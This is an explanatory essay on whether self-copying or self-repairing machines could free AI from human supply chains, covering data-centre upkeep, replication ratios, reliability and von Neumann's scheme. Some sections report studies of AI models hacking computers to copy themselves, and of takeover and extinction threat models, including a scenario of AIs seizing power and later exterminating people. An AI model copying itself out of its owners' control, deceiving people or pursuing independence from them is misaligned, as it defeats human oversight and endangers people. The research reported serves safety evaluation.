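# Would self-replication or self-repair free advanced machines from human supply chains, and why would developers build them?

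## What do machines need from people today, and what would independence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that run on physical equipment, including chips, cables, cooling systems, power stations and buildings. People make, install and repair this equipment. Machines could in principle take over some of that work by making working copies of themselves or repairing their own failed parts. If they took over all of it, AI systems would no longer depend on miners, electricians or chip workers.

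The human supply chain is the sequence of mines, plants, factories and carriers that turns raw materials into finished machines and their spare parts. Would the ability to copy or repair themselves free advanced machines from it? And why would a company build machines with these abilities when it can keep paying people?

### From a server rack back to the mine

Abilene, Texas, is the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that in April 2026 four of the site's eight buildings were running and drew about 0.6 gigawatts, half the planned total. Each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI.

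Technicians look after such hardware largely by hand. In a job notice, Fluidstack, a company that runs GPU clusters, says technicians routinely reseat and swap network, power and data cables, replace server trays, and inspect equipment by eye to catch faults before they interrupt service. OpenAI's job advertisement *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* is for a senior person to handle harder cases in Abilene five days a week. That person traces recurring failures to their cause and arranges repairs and replacements with Oracle's staff and the equipment makers. They also help plan the stock of spare parts, since even on-site repairs often depend on deliveries.

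Few people work on site for an investment of this size. Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 lasting jobs at Abilene, though that figure included an expansion which OpenAI has since given up. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, puts the usual range for large centres at dozens to a few hundred, and Meta expects a little over 300 at its $10 billion site in El Paso. These figures don't show that data centres nearly run themselves, because they leave out construction workers. Abilene had more than 6,400 of them a day by Oracle's count, many in skilled trades such as electrical work and plumbing. Builders also keep coming back. Goldman and Rapp (2026), in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center*, report that AI data centres are never really finished, because owners extend them in phases over decades and refit older ones for new hardware.

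The Abilene campus gets its electricity from the Texas grid and from gas turbines on the site. Cleanview puts the turbines' initial capacity at 360 megawatts, less than a third of what the full campus would draw. Without the grid, the campus would have to cut most of its power use, and the turbines would still need gas that others extract and pipe in. This power supply depends on line crews, pipeline workers and turbine mechanics.

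The servers come from assembly plants, including one that SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn operate at another Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio. The chips inside the servers come from fabrication plants, or fabs, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss what people still do in a fab, though their answers to the title question differ by decades. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work. People remain because the machines break down at all hours, and because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that workers have but nobody has written down.

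Fabs buy their equipment from specialised toolmakers, whose engineers install the machines and return to service them. The most famous is the lithography machine, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Other firms make the wafers, starting from high-purity quartz out of a few specialised mines, and other mines supply the metals. Machinery does most of the digging, but Lee points out that the remaining human tasks are scattered around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Similarly, a worker has to be on site to climb a pole and replace a fibre-optic cable.

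Globaia's online atlas maps the whole chain from raw materials to AI services, with 109 stages and 213 dependencies between them. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of those stages. Any such map has to leave some dependencies out, since miners need trucks and truck factories need steel. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, but she would like somebody to count them.

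Despite automation, no major link in the supply chain works without people. Cotra uses farming as an example in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and the harvest would be zero, just as it would have been a thousand years ago. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point in economic terms: human labour has always complemented machines, so a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. To be independent, machines would have to work without human labour at every link they rely on.

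### What "it copies itself" can mean

Self-replication means that a machine, or a group of machines, makes a working copy of itself. A factory full of different machines replicates itself if its machines can together build a second such factory, even if no single robot there can build another robot. Self-repair means that a machine, or a group of machines, restores its own failed parts, with or without spare parts from outside.

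People often use "self-replication" for software copying too, which means running the same AI program on another computer and creates no new hardware. RAND, a US research organisation, ran a crisis exercise in which players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Such agents could multiply fast and do great damage, but they would still run on computers that people had built and were powering. An AI population could also grow for a time by shrinking its programs so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects these savings to run out, after which further growth would require more equipment.

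For physical copying, everything depends on what the machines start with. The cases run from easy to very hard:

| What people supply | What the machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Working computers (software only) | Start the same program on another computer | All the physical work |
| Finished modules, such as a complete robot arm | Join the modules into another machine | Make the modules and everything in them |
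| Finished parts, such as motors, bearings and chips | Assemble the parts into another machine | Make the parts |
| Refined materials, such as steel bar, plastic and silicon wafers | Make the parts, then assemble them | Mine, smelt and refine; generate power |
| Nothing: the machines gather raw materials and energy themselves | Mine, refine, generate power, make parts and assemble | Nothing |

A news report could say that a robot copies itself whenever it builds a second robot from crates of parts, but the size of the achievement depends on what the crates held. If they held two finished arms and a finished body, the robot has shown that it can fit large pieces together. If they held loose motors and circuit boards, it has done the job of an assembly worker, and the motor factory and the chip fab are as necessary as before. If they held steel bar and silicon wafers, the robot must have a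 chip fab on site, and it has achieved far more.

Engineers use the term closure for the share of what a system needs to copy itself that it makes or gathers on its own. A system with full closure imports nothing. Any other system depends on imported parts, usually chips and motors, which the literature on replicating machines calls "vitamins" because they are essential in small quantities. A high closure figure can therefore overstate a system's independence. A robot that casts its own frame and housing but imports its chips may make nine-tenths of itself by weight and still be unable to copy itself once the chip supply stops.

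The same degrees of independence apply to repair. A robot that swaps server trays at Abilene would replace the technician who does it now, but it would still need the people at the server plant and the fab, and it would be useless once the spare trays ran out. To repair things without outside help, machines must be able to make the spare parts, which would take them much of the way to making whole machines.

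*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what the highest level of independence might look like: an industrial base that extracts materials, makes parts, assembles robots, builds new factories and power plants, and produces the chips for the AI that controls the robots. This base would be enormous, but the definition of independence doesn't depend on size. Cotra speculates that AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Neither system has been built, but both would start from raw materials and energy, and the microscopic machines would have a far shorter supply chain.

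### Self-sufficiency, extinction and takeover

Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems and their physical equipment to maintain and increase their numbers with no human labour. The idea has drawn attention chiefly because of its bearing on the worst outcomes that people fear from AI. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or gases that heat the planet. Its authors concluded that an AI would need four things, as reported in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025):

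- the objective of causing human extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they take actions on its behalf and fail to detect it.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explained the reason for the third item. People are numerous and dispersed, and some communities would isolate themselves from a plague, so an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, when nobody would be running the power stations. Vermeer's team judged that the attempt would fail if any of the four items were missing. Some optimists go further and treat AI's dependence on people as a protection.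 A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), for example, argues that an AI without robust support of its own would not survive any collapse it caused.

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a stricter standard, which she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. It covers a set of AI systems together with their chips, their robots, and the industry that produces and powers it all. The population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", up to hard physical limits. Just to stay powered on, the AIs would have to direct robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would need to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. Over the long run they would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and protect themselves against rare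 disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra's standard is much stricter than RAND's. A stockpile of spare parts and fuel might meet RAND's condition if it kept enough machines running until the last survivors were dead, but it could never meet Cotra's, because it would run out. Her argument that AIs would need self-sufficiency before killing everyone assumes that they want to outlast the people they kill. An AI indifferent to its own future would only need to keep running until everyone was dead.

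In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures intermediate degrees of independence by what happens to output when people leave. A sector reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce some output without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Independence can also be measured by how many workers the machines still need. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled workers, who wear head cameras and take the AI's directions through earpieces. Lee agreed that such directed labour could arrive a decade or more before robots replace people entirely, but thought it would take closer to tens of millions of workers. The number matters for safety because, Cotra argues, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced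 people or willing defectors could provide all the human help an AI needs.

That possibility shows why independence and takeover are separate events. Rulers have always depended on the labour of those they rule, and an AI could too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as people across most tasks, declare themselves the new government and win the war that follows with the help of human allies. The survivors live pleasantly under their control and keep running the economy. The two systems then privately build a fleet of robots and a self-contained economy, and they exterminate people once that economy no longer needs them. The scenario is a story and doesn't show how likely these events are, but it is coherent for the systems to take power before they can do without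 people. Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for AI self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

In the reverse order, machines could run every mine and fab and still follow their owners' instructions. Independence would remove one restraint on an AI that meant harm. Cotra thinks AI systems that had gone well beyond bare self-sufficiency, to supremacy in their own production, could trivially take over if they wanted to.

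Cotra's definition also depends on deployment as well as capability, which she regards as a strength. Suppose an AI could run robots well enough to build and maintain a power plant, but companies still employed people to do it. If everyone then died, the AI might not build the robots it needed before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some clever way out. The AI population would not have been self-sufficient, despite having the ability, because nobody had put the robots in place. Cotra expects chip makers, toolmakers and AI companies to race to deploy such robots as soon as the technology works. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest.

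## Can machines that are easily copied do without repair?

Repair usually differs from one breakdown to the next, while building a machine follows the same steps every time. To repair a machine, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a part, open the machine, fit a new part and test the result. If robots could build robots, they might be able to skip repair and abandon broken units.

One argument for skipping repair is that a population lasts as long as new members arrive at least as fast as old ones fail, whether or not the failed ones could have been repaired. Most insects live for less than a year, yet insects have existed for some 400 million years. Giving up repair would also make the machines cheaper, because designers could glue the housings shut, leave out access panels and fault sensors, and avoid having to automate the technician's job. An AI with such robots would not need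 each one to last long, provided that the next was quick to make.

In a conversation with Cotra, Lee comes close to this position while arguing that a real economy needs far more than a thousand humanoid bodies. If an AI needed only a thousand, Lee says, it could get by with robots that broke down once a week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But repairing a robot and replacing it take very different amounts of work, as a simple calculation shows.

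### The replication ratio

The replication ratio is the average number of working copies a machine produces before it wears out. For a robot that only builds robots, it equals the robot's working life divided by the labour needed for one copy. Suppose a robot lasts 10,000 working hours, or about fourteen months of running day and night, and a new one takes 4,000 robot-hours to build, including the work of making its parts. Each robot then builds an average of 10,000 / 4,000 = 2.5 copies. A hundred robots build 250, and those build 625, so the population grows without any repairs.

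Robots that also do other work make fewer copies of themselves. To keep their numbers steady, each of these robots must spend 4,000 of its 10,000 hours building a successor. In a steady population of 1,000, about 400 would be building replacements at any time, leaving 600 for all other work.

A copy adds to a population's growth only if it can itself reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, defines fitness in the same way, as the mean number of offspring that can reproduce. Hintze tested small language models that write out a program from which the next model is trained. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 copies of that program were exact. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal. Robots would have a similar problem, since a robot with a slightly bent arm may walk and lift well but build useless robots. If each robot made 2.5 copies, up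 to 60 per cent of the copies could be unable to reproduce before the population began to shrink.

The ratio of 2.5 is also only an average, so a small population could still die out by chance. If breakdowns and completed copies both occur at random, at the average rates above, the line descended from a single robot has a 40 per cent chance (4,000 / 10,000) of dying out. With ten robots, the chance that every line dies out is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. This figure assumes that the robots fail independently, but identical machines share weaknesses. A bad batch of bearings or a faulty software update could stop all of them in the same week, leaving none to make copies.

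Counting the hours spent making parts matters most. Suppose final assembly takes 400 of the 4,000 hours and human factories do the rest. Counting assembly alone would give a ratio of 25 and suggest that the robots were multiplying very fast, when deliveries of parts would actually set the limit. If outsiders send enough parts for 100 robots a month and each robot lasts fourteen months, the population levels off at about 1,400, however fast the robots assemble the parts. When deliveries stop, the last robot wears out about fourteen months after the last kit. For this reason, Freitas and Merkle (2004) hold in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, that a proper description of a replicator must name the inputs it starts from.

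The same calculation applies to Lee's thousand robots. A robot that breaks for good after a week has worked at most 168 hours, so if a new one takes 4,000 robot-hours to build, it would take the entire working lives of 24 robots to build one replacement. Replacing all thousand every week would take 4 million robot-hours, but the fleet has only 168,000 available. If each breakdown instead needed a ten-hour repair, repairs would take 10,000 robot-hours a week, about 6 per cent of the time available. Repairs or deliveries from a human factory could keep a fleet this fragile running, but self-copying could not.

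### Long builds and frequent breakdowns

The robot's life of 10,000 hours in the first example was an assumption. A machine that makes most of its own parts will need many parts, which makes a long life harder to achieve.

Consider a part so reliable that it fails on average once in 10 million hours. By itself it would run for more than a thousand years. Now put 10,000 such parts into one machine and make every one essential, so that the machine stops when any of them fails. The failure rates add up:

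10,000 × (1 / 10,000,000 per hour) = 1 / 1,000 per hour

The mean time between failures, the average running time between breakdowns, has dropped from a thousand years to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/1,000). If this machine takes 5,000 hours to copy itself, the chance that it finishes without a breakdown is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent.

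If the first breakdown is final and the half-built copy is lost with the machine, the replication ratio is about 0.007, so it would take nearly 150 machines to leave one descendant. If other machines could finish the abandoned copies, the ratio would rise to 0.2, but the population would still die out because each machine works only 1,000 hours on average and a copy takes 5,000 hours to build.

Sharing the work among more machines doesn't change this result, because each copy is finished sooner but takes just as many machine-hours. Hall finds something similar for growth in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. A replicator with two cooperating constructors builds twice as fast as a replicator with one, but if it is also twice as complex, its population grows no faster. Specialised units do help, as on an assembly line, because each is simpler and quicker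 than a general-purpose one. In terms of the replication ratio, specialisation reduces the labour in each copy.

If the machine can be repaired, breakdowns delay the copy only slightly. A 5,000-hour build would have five breakdowns on average. If each takes ten hours to repair, the build finishes 50 hours late, a delay of 1 per cent. Even if each repair took 100 hours, the delay would be only 10 per cent. The repairs use five spare parts, compared with the 10,000 parts in the copy. But something that still works has to do the repairs, and a stopped machine may not be able to fix itself. In a passage from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the roboticist Curt Bererton expects robots to repair one another to reduce downtime in automated factories and mines.

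The alternative is redundancy, in which the designers fit two of every part so that the machine stops only if both parts in a pair fail. Suppose the machine now has 20,000 parts and takes 10,000 hours to copy. In that time, each part has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the chance that both parts in a given pair fail is 1 in 1,000,000. With 10,000 pairs, the machine has about a 99 per cent chance of finishing its copy.

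| Design of the machine | Average running time before it stops for good | Time to build a copy | Working copies per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair; half-built copies are lost | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 0.007 |
| No repair; other machines finish half-built copies | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 0.2 |
| No repair; two of every part | about 89,000 hours | 10,000 hours | about 8 |
| Ten-hour repairs with spare parts | as long as the spares last | about 5,050 hours | depends on the spares |

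The third row somewhat overstates the benefit of redundancy, because it assumes that parts never wear out with age, that the second member of a pair takes over instantly, and that a failed part does not damage its neighbours. A power surge or a cloud of metal dust may well destroy both members of a pair at once, and it isn't practical to duplicate every part, especially the main frame. But the row shows that a complex replicator could in principle keep working without anyone opening it for repairs, provided that it carries its spares inside it.

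If a machine has neither repair nor redundancy, doubling the number of essential parts makes it fail twice as often. If building time grows in proportion to the number of parts, each copy also takes twice as long, so the ratio of lifetime to building time falls to a quarter. With the figures used here, and if other machines finish abandoned copies, the break-even point is about 4,500 parts.

The assumption of 1,000 hours between stops is also generous by present standards. In a comment on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which proposes an automated machine shop called the Autofac, a former employee describes a company that had been trying for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its robotic machining cells commonly ran unattended for six hours or more. Most of the interruptions would have been for minor jobs, such as changing a worn cutting tool or clearing tangled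 metal shavings, but with six hours between stops, a 5,000-hour build would need human help about 800 times.

The no-repair argument is much stronger for small machines that copy themselves quickly. Hall describes a hypothetical molecular robot arm made of about ten million atoms. Assembling another would take 100 billion steps, or about 28 hours at a million steps a second, so an arm would only need to last a little over a day on average for its numbers to grow. The same would be true of the microscopic, bacteria-like machines that Cotra imagines. But even real bacteria, some of which can divide in twenty minutes, have elaborate machinery for repairing their DNA. A population can survive the loss of individual cells, but a line of cells that let errors build up in its genes would soon stop producing cells that work.

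### Programs that copy themselves

Software comes closest to meeting the argument's conditions. A program doesn't wear out, and Hintze notes that copying a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, takes few resources and is exact. If one copy becomes corrupted, an intact one can replace it, so copying serves as repair.

AI systems have become much better at copying themselves. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to spread across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new computer and stay there. AISI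 judged that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

By the following year, models could complete the later stages. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that one open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) set up a working copy of itself on another computer in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI developer Anthropic, succeeded in 81 per cent, although it copied a different model's weights because it had no access to its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 6 per cent. In one trial, a model made a chain of three copies on computers in different countries in under three hours, without human help. All the target computers were deliberately easy to break into.

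In the newest tests, from October 2026, Anthropic examined whether AI models could copy themselves without data centres. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence, and Anthropic expected them to catch up by the end of the year. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the whole process, in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

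These results show what the models can do when the obstacles are low. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected in Nolan's report that the tests had been set up to succeed, since the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target machines unprotected. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers made a similar concession, calling the results an upper bound and writing that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The question of repair depends on what a rogue replicator would need in order to last, and hardly at all on whether one is months or years away.

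Up to a point, such a population would behave as the no-repair argument predicts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes AI agents spreading through an isolated test network. Each agent was fragile and often failed at its task, but the population was resilient. When one agent failed, the others kept trying until one got through, so no single failure could stop the population and nobody had to repair the failed agents.

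But copying software adds no hardware. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes programs that replicate inside a computer as copying an organism's description, while the host system does the construction.

In the tests by Air and colleagues, each working copy of an open-weight model took up at least one data-centre GPU. Experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* think these hardware needs limit how far a full model could spread. Smaller devices lower this barrier but run models slowly. Saxton notes that Anthropic ran a mid-sized model on 15 cheap television boxes linked together, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

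Suppose a million suitable computers exist, and an AI program doubles its numbers every three days. It could fill them all in about twenty doublings, or two months. After that, it would need more computers to keep growing. If nobody makes new ones and each lasts five years on average, about 370,000 will be left after five years, 135,000 after ten and 18,000 after twenty. Faster copying would fill the computers sooner but wouldn't slow this decline, because copying a program doesn't replace hardware. Each new copy takes memory and processor time from other work the computer could have done.

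Programs can partly get round this by spending money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a file-sharing server program that pays in Bitcoin to rent another server for each new copy of itself. If enough programs did this, the companies renting out servers would buy more of them, so the copying would lead to new hardware, but through the ordinary supply chain, with people at every stage. The astronomer Robert Jastrow anticipated this arrangement with the line "We are the reproductive organs of the computer," which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes.

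### Disposable bodies and servers that nobody mends

Biologists have a well-developed account of when repair is worthwhile. Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory in 1977 to explain why animals age. The soma is all of the body except the germ line, the cells that pass genes on to offspring. An animal has limited energy, which it can use to maintain its body or to reproduce. Most wild mice die within a year from cold, hunger or predators, so a mouse that used energy to keep its body sound for a decade would usually die long before it benefited. Natural selection favours mice that repair themselves just well enough for the life they are likely to have and put the remaining energy into offspring.

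The replication ratio gives the same rule for robots. Suppose that making the robot from the first example repairable, with access panels, fault sensors and a repair tool, raises the labour in each copy from 4,000 hours to 5,000. The robot's life must then rise from 10,000 hours to 12,500 to keep the ratio at 2.5. If repair would double its life, the equipment is well worth adding. If the robot works in a mine where falling rock crushes most machines within a year, it is better to leave the equipment out and replace robots as they are destroyed.

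Kirkwood's theory is about how much repair an animal should do, however, and the amount is never zero. Mice heal wounds, replace the lining of the gut every few days and constantly repair their DNA. The theory also depends on the germ line staying in good condition, because a body is disposable only if the instructions and machinery for making the next one survive. A robot population would likewise have to protect its designs, its software and the precise gauges it uses to check new parts.

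Some units can go further than the mouse and do without copying as well as most repair. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* uses the red blood cell as a model for tiny special-purpose machines. A red blood cell is small and simple because it carries neither the equipment nor the instructions for making another. Machines built this way could run on stored fuel for a short time and then stop working. Human red blood cells last about four months, so the supply would run out within that time if the bone marrow didn't make about two million new ones every second.

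Engineers already run some machines without repairing them. In this practice, called fail in place, they leave broken units where they are and rely on the rest. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed capsule of servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland for two years. Six of the 855 servers failed, while eight of 135 failed in a comparison group on land. Microsoft attributed the difference mainly to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and to the absence of people bumping into things. Equipment of this kind lost little by going without repair, and may have benefited from having no technicians nearby.

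Satellites are the largest example. Operators normally replace a satellite that fails, although a few have been repaired in orbit, most famously the Hubble Space Telescope. SpaceX designs its Starlink internet satellites to last about five years. A fleet of 10,000 such satellites needs 2,000 new ones a year to stay the same size, so even without repair crews in orbit it depends heavily on factories and rockets on the ground. The same would be true of the orbital data centres that several companies now plan to build. Google announced one such project, Suncatcher, in late 2025. Its satellites would carry the company's own AI chips, which technicians could not reach once in orbit.

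All of these systems either shrink slowly or receive new units from somewhere else. The Orkney capsule had no way to replace failed servers, and Starlink would be gone within a decade or so if the launches stopped. Designers can eliminate repair at the place where the machines work, but someone still has to make the replacements in a factory, which itself breaks down and needs repair.

### Where the replacement parts come from

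Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling advanced AI, argues that every physical component has a limited lifespan because its structure erodes in ways nobody can fully predict. Ellen concludes that an AI maintaining its own components would realistically have to make replacement parts too, and so run the mines, chemical plants and factories they come from. This is the first step in a longer and much more contested argument that the needs of such machinery would eventually push the environment outside the range in which people can live. Critics of the longer argument reply that a capable AI could detect and correct its errors before they built up. That reply does not refute the first step, because error correction can keep a file intact indefinitely but does not repair a worn bearing.

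Ellen's claim is hard to dispute for maintenance that must continue indefinitely. The research group AI Impacts points out that the electricity grid alone contains countless parts that can break and then need newly made replacements. Stockpiling spares can delay the need for new parts, possibly by many years, and so can cannibalisation, which means taking parts from some machines to keep others running, but both sources eventually run out. However, Ellen's claim doesn't require each machine to make its own parts, or even to be repairable. It is compatible with robots that are never repaired, as long as a factory elsewhere keeps making new ones.

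A population of robots that replaces its broken members must be able to make all the same parts as one that repairs them, because a new robot contains at least one of every part that can fail in an old one. Replacement avoids the work of diagnosing faults and opening machines, but it takes far more parts. If one motor breaks, the population has to build a whole new robot and scrap thousands of parts that still work, unless it recycles them.

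Self-repair in modular robots, which consist of many interchangeable units, also requires a supply of new parts. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes it as detecting a failed module, ejecting it and putting in a good one. The survey calls self-reproduction "the ultimate form of self-repair", but its reproducing robots draw on an infinite supply of parts, which a machine population cut off from people lacks.

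Replacing a broken robot counts as repair of the colony, though not of the robot itself. A colony that discards a broken robot and builds another repairs itself, just as a body maintains itself by making new blood cells. Hall's definition of a self-replicating system fits this view, since it requires the system to produce every kind of unit it contains.

The condition applies to each kind of machine separately, so an abundance of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose a machine economy builds robots at a ratio of 2.5 but cannot make the lithography machines that print its chips. The robots will multiply until the last lithography machine fails, and after that nobody can make the chips that new robots need. An economy can lose a thousand robots a week without trouble if it makes a thousand more, but many of the most important items, such as chip fabs and large power stations, are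 few in number and take years to replace. The reliability calculation applies fully to these plants, which people keep running today by repairing them constantly.

Individual machines can do without repair if they are simple, numerous and quick to build, and if the replication ratio stays above one, counting all the labour and only the copies that work. Programs can also do without it while there are computers to run them. A large replicator with thousands of essential parts needs internal repair or redundancy. The economy as a whole cannot do without repair, because replacing its broken machines is a way of repairing it. It can keep replacing them without people only if it makes every kind of part it uses.

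## How much of themselves can machines make?

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. It is therefore logically possible for a machine economy to make every part it uses. Engineers have found the idea much harder to put into practice, mostly because of problems that von Neumann set aside.

### Von Neumann's scheme

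To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it seems that the description must also describe itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped this regress by using one description in two ways. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list the four components of the scheme:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
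- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on in turn;
- a stored description, written φ(A + B + C), of how to build the constructor, copier and controller.

The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the machine joins the duplicate description to the new equipment, completing a second (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it mechanically, like a photocopier.

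Under this scheme, a factory could also make products as well as copy itself. If the description includes another machine, D, each copy comes with a D attached. Living cells use a similar arrangement, in which ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions and separate enzymes copy the DNA. Von Neumann described his scheme several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann's scheme shows that machines aren't always limited to making machines simpler than themselves, though it doesn't show that anyone can build the constructor. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) mentions an old objection that machines do have this limit. The argument is that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line.

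### Parts, energy and precision

Von Neumann imagined his physical machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, tests what kind it is, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. As few as eight kinds of part might be enough, including girders, artificial muscles and a soldering device. The whole machine might contain hundreds of thousands or millions of parts, and the sea supplies them all. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes what von Neumann wrote about this: "There is no question of producing matter out of nothing."

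He also saw that the problem would be trivial if the parts were complicated enough. NASA's team imagined a robot complete except for one fuse. Another robot of the same type copies itself by inserting the fuse. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* accepts this as replication, since the inputs are stated, but notes that robots lacking only a fuse would be expensive to buy.

Supplying a replicator with ready-made components can also make it more dependent on them. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus in a test tube with a constant supply of the enzyme that copies it. Within seventy generations the molecule had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. It copied itself extremely fast, but it had lost the instructions for making the enzyme and could no longer survive outside the tube. Designers who can count on cheap chips and motors have a similar reason to leave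 the production of both out of a robot factory.

Von Neumann also put off the question of energy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says he thought of adding a battery to the list of parts, but he died in 1957 without finishing the design.

His model also ignores precision, because it treats a part as either right or wrong, while real parts are always slightly off. Suppose each machine tool passes its errors on to the next tool and adds another 2 micrometres, and a tool is useless once it is 20 micrometres out. If the errors always point the same way, the tools stop being usable after ten generations. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and typically grow with the square root of the number of generations, so the tools last about a hundred generations.

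Machinists long ago found ways to make accurate parts without relying on the accuracy of the parent machine. To make a flat surface, they take three metal plates, compare them in pairs and scrape off the high spots. They need three because a hollow plate can fit a bulging one perfectly, but three plates can all fit one another only if all are flat. A self-copying factory would need methods like this for every critical dimension, and the instruments to check the results.

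Recent models still make von Neumann's assumptions. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) simulated six kinds of small machine that sort blocks, copy a coded tape and assemble more machines. The machines are built from five types of block, which are in essentially unlimited supply. The simulation has no gravity, and blocks never come apart once glued together, so the machines never need repair.

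### Matter, energy and information

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own needs that a system meets. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* divides closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can handle and shape materials in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it generates enough power in the right forms, and information closure if it can direct all the work.

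NASA's team added three tests for parts: whether the system can make every kind, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A workshop might be able to make bearings, but only five good ones a week. If each copy of the workshop contains 400, the bearings alone take 80 weeks.

In principle the design procedure is simple. The engineers list every part in the factory and identify those it cannot make. They add a machine to make each missing part, then repeat the check, because the new machines may also contain parts the factory cannot make. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Whenever the writer corrects one number, the spelling of the new number changes the other counts.

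Whether the procedure ever ends depends on an average. Suppose that each kind of part requires, on average, *k* further kinds of part that were not yet on the list. Starting from *n* kinds, the full list grows to

*n* + *nk* + *nk*² + … = *n* / (1 − *k*)

provided that *k* is less than one. With 1,000 kinds of part to begin with and *k* at 0.9, the final list has 10,000 kinds. At 0.99 it has 100,000, and at one or above it never ends. So a small change in how many tools and parts the machines share can make the smallest complete factory ten times as complicated.

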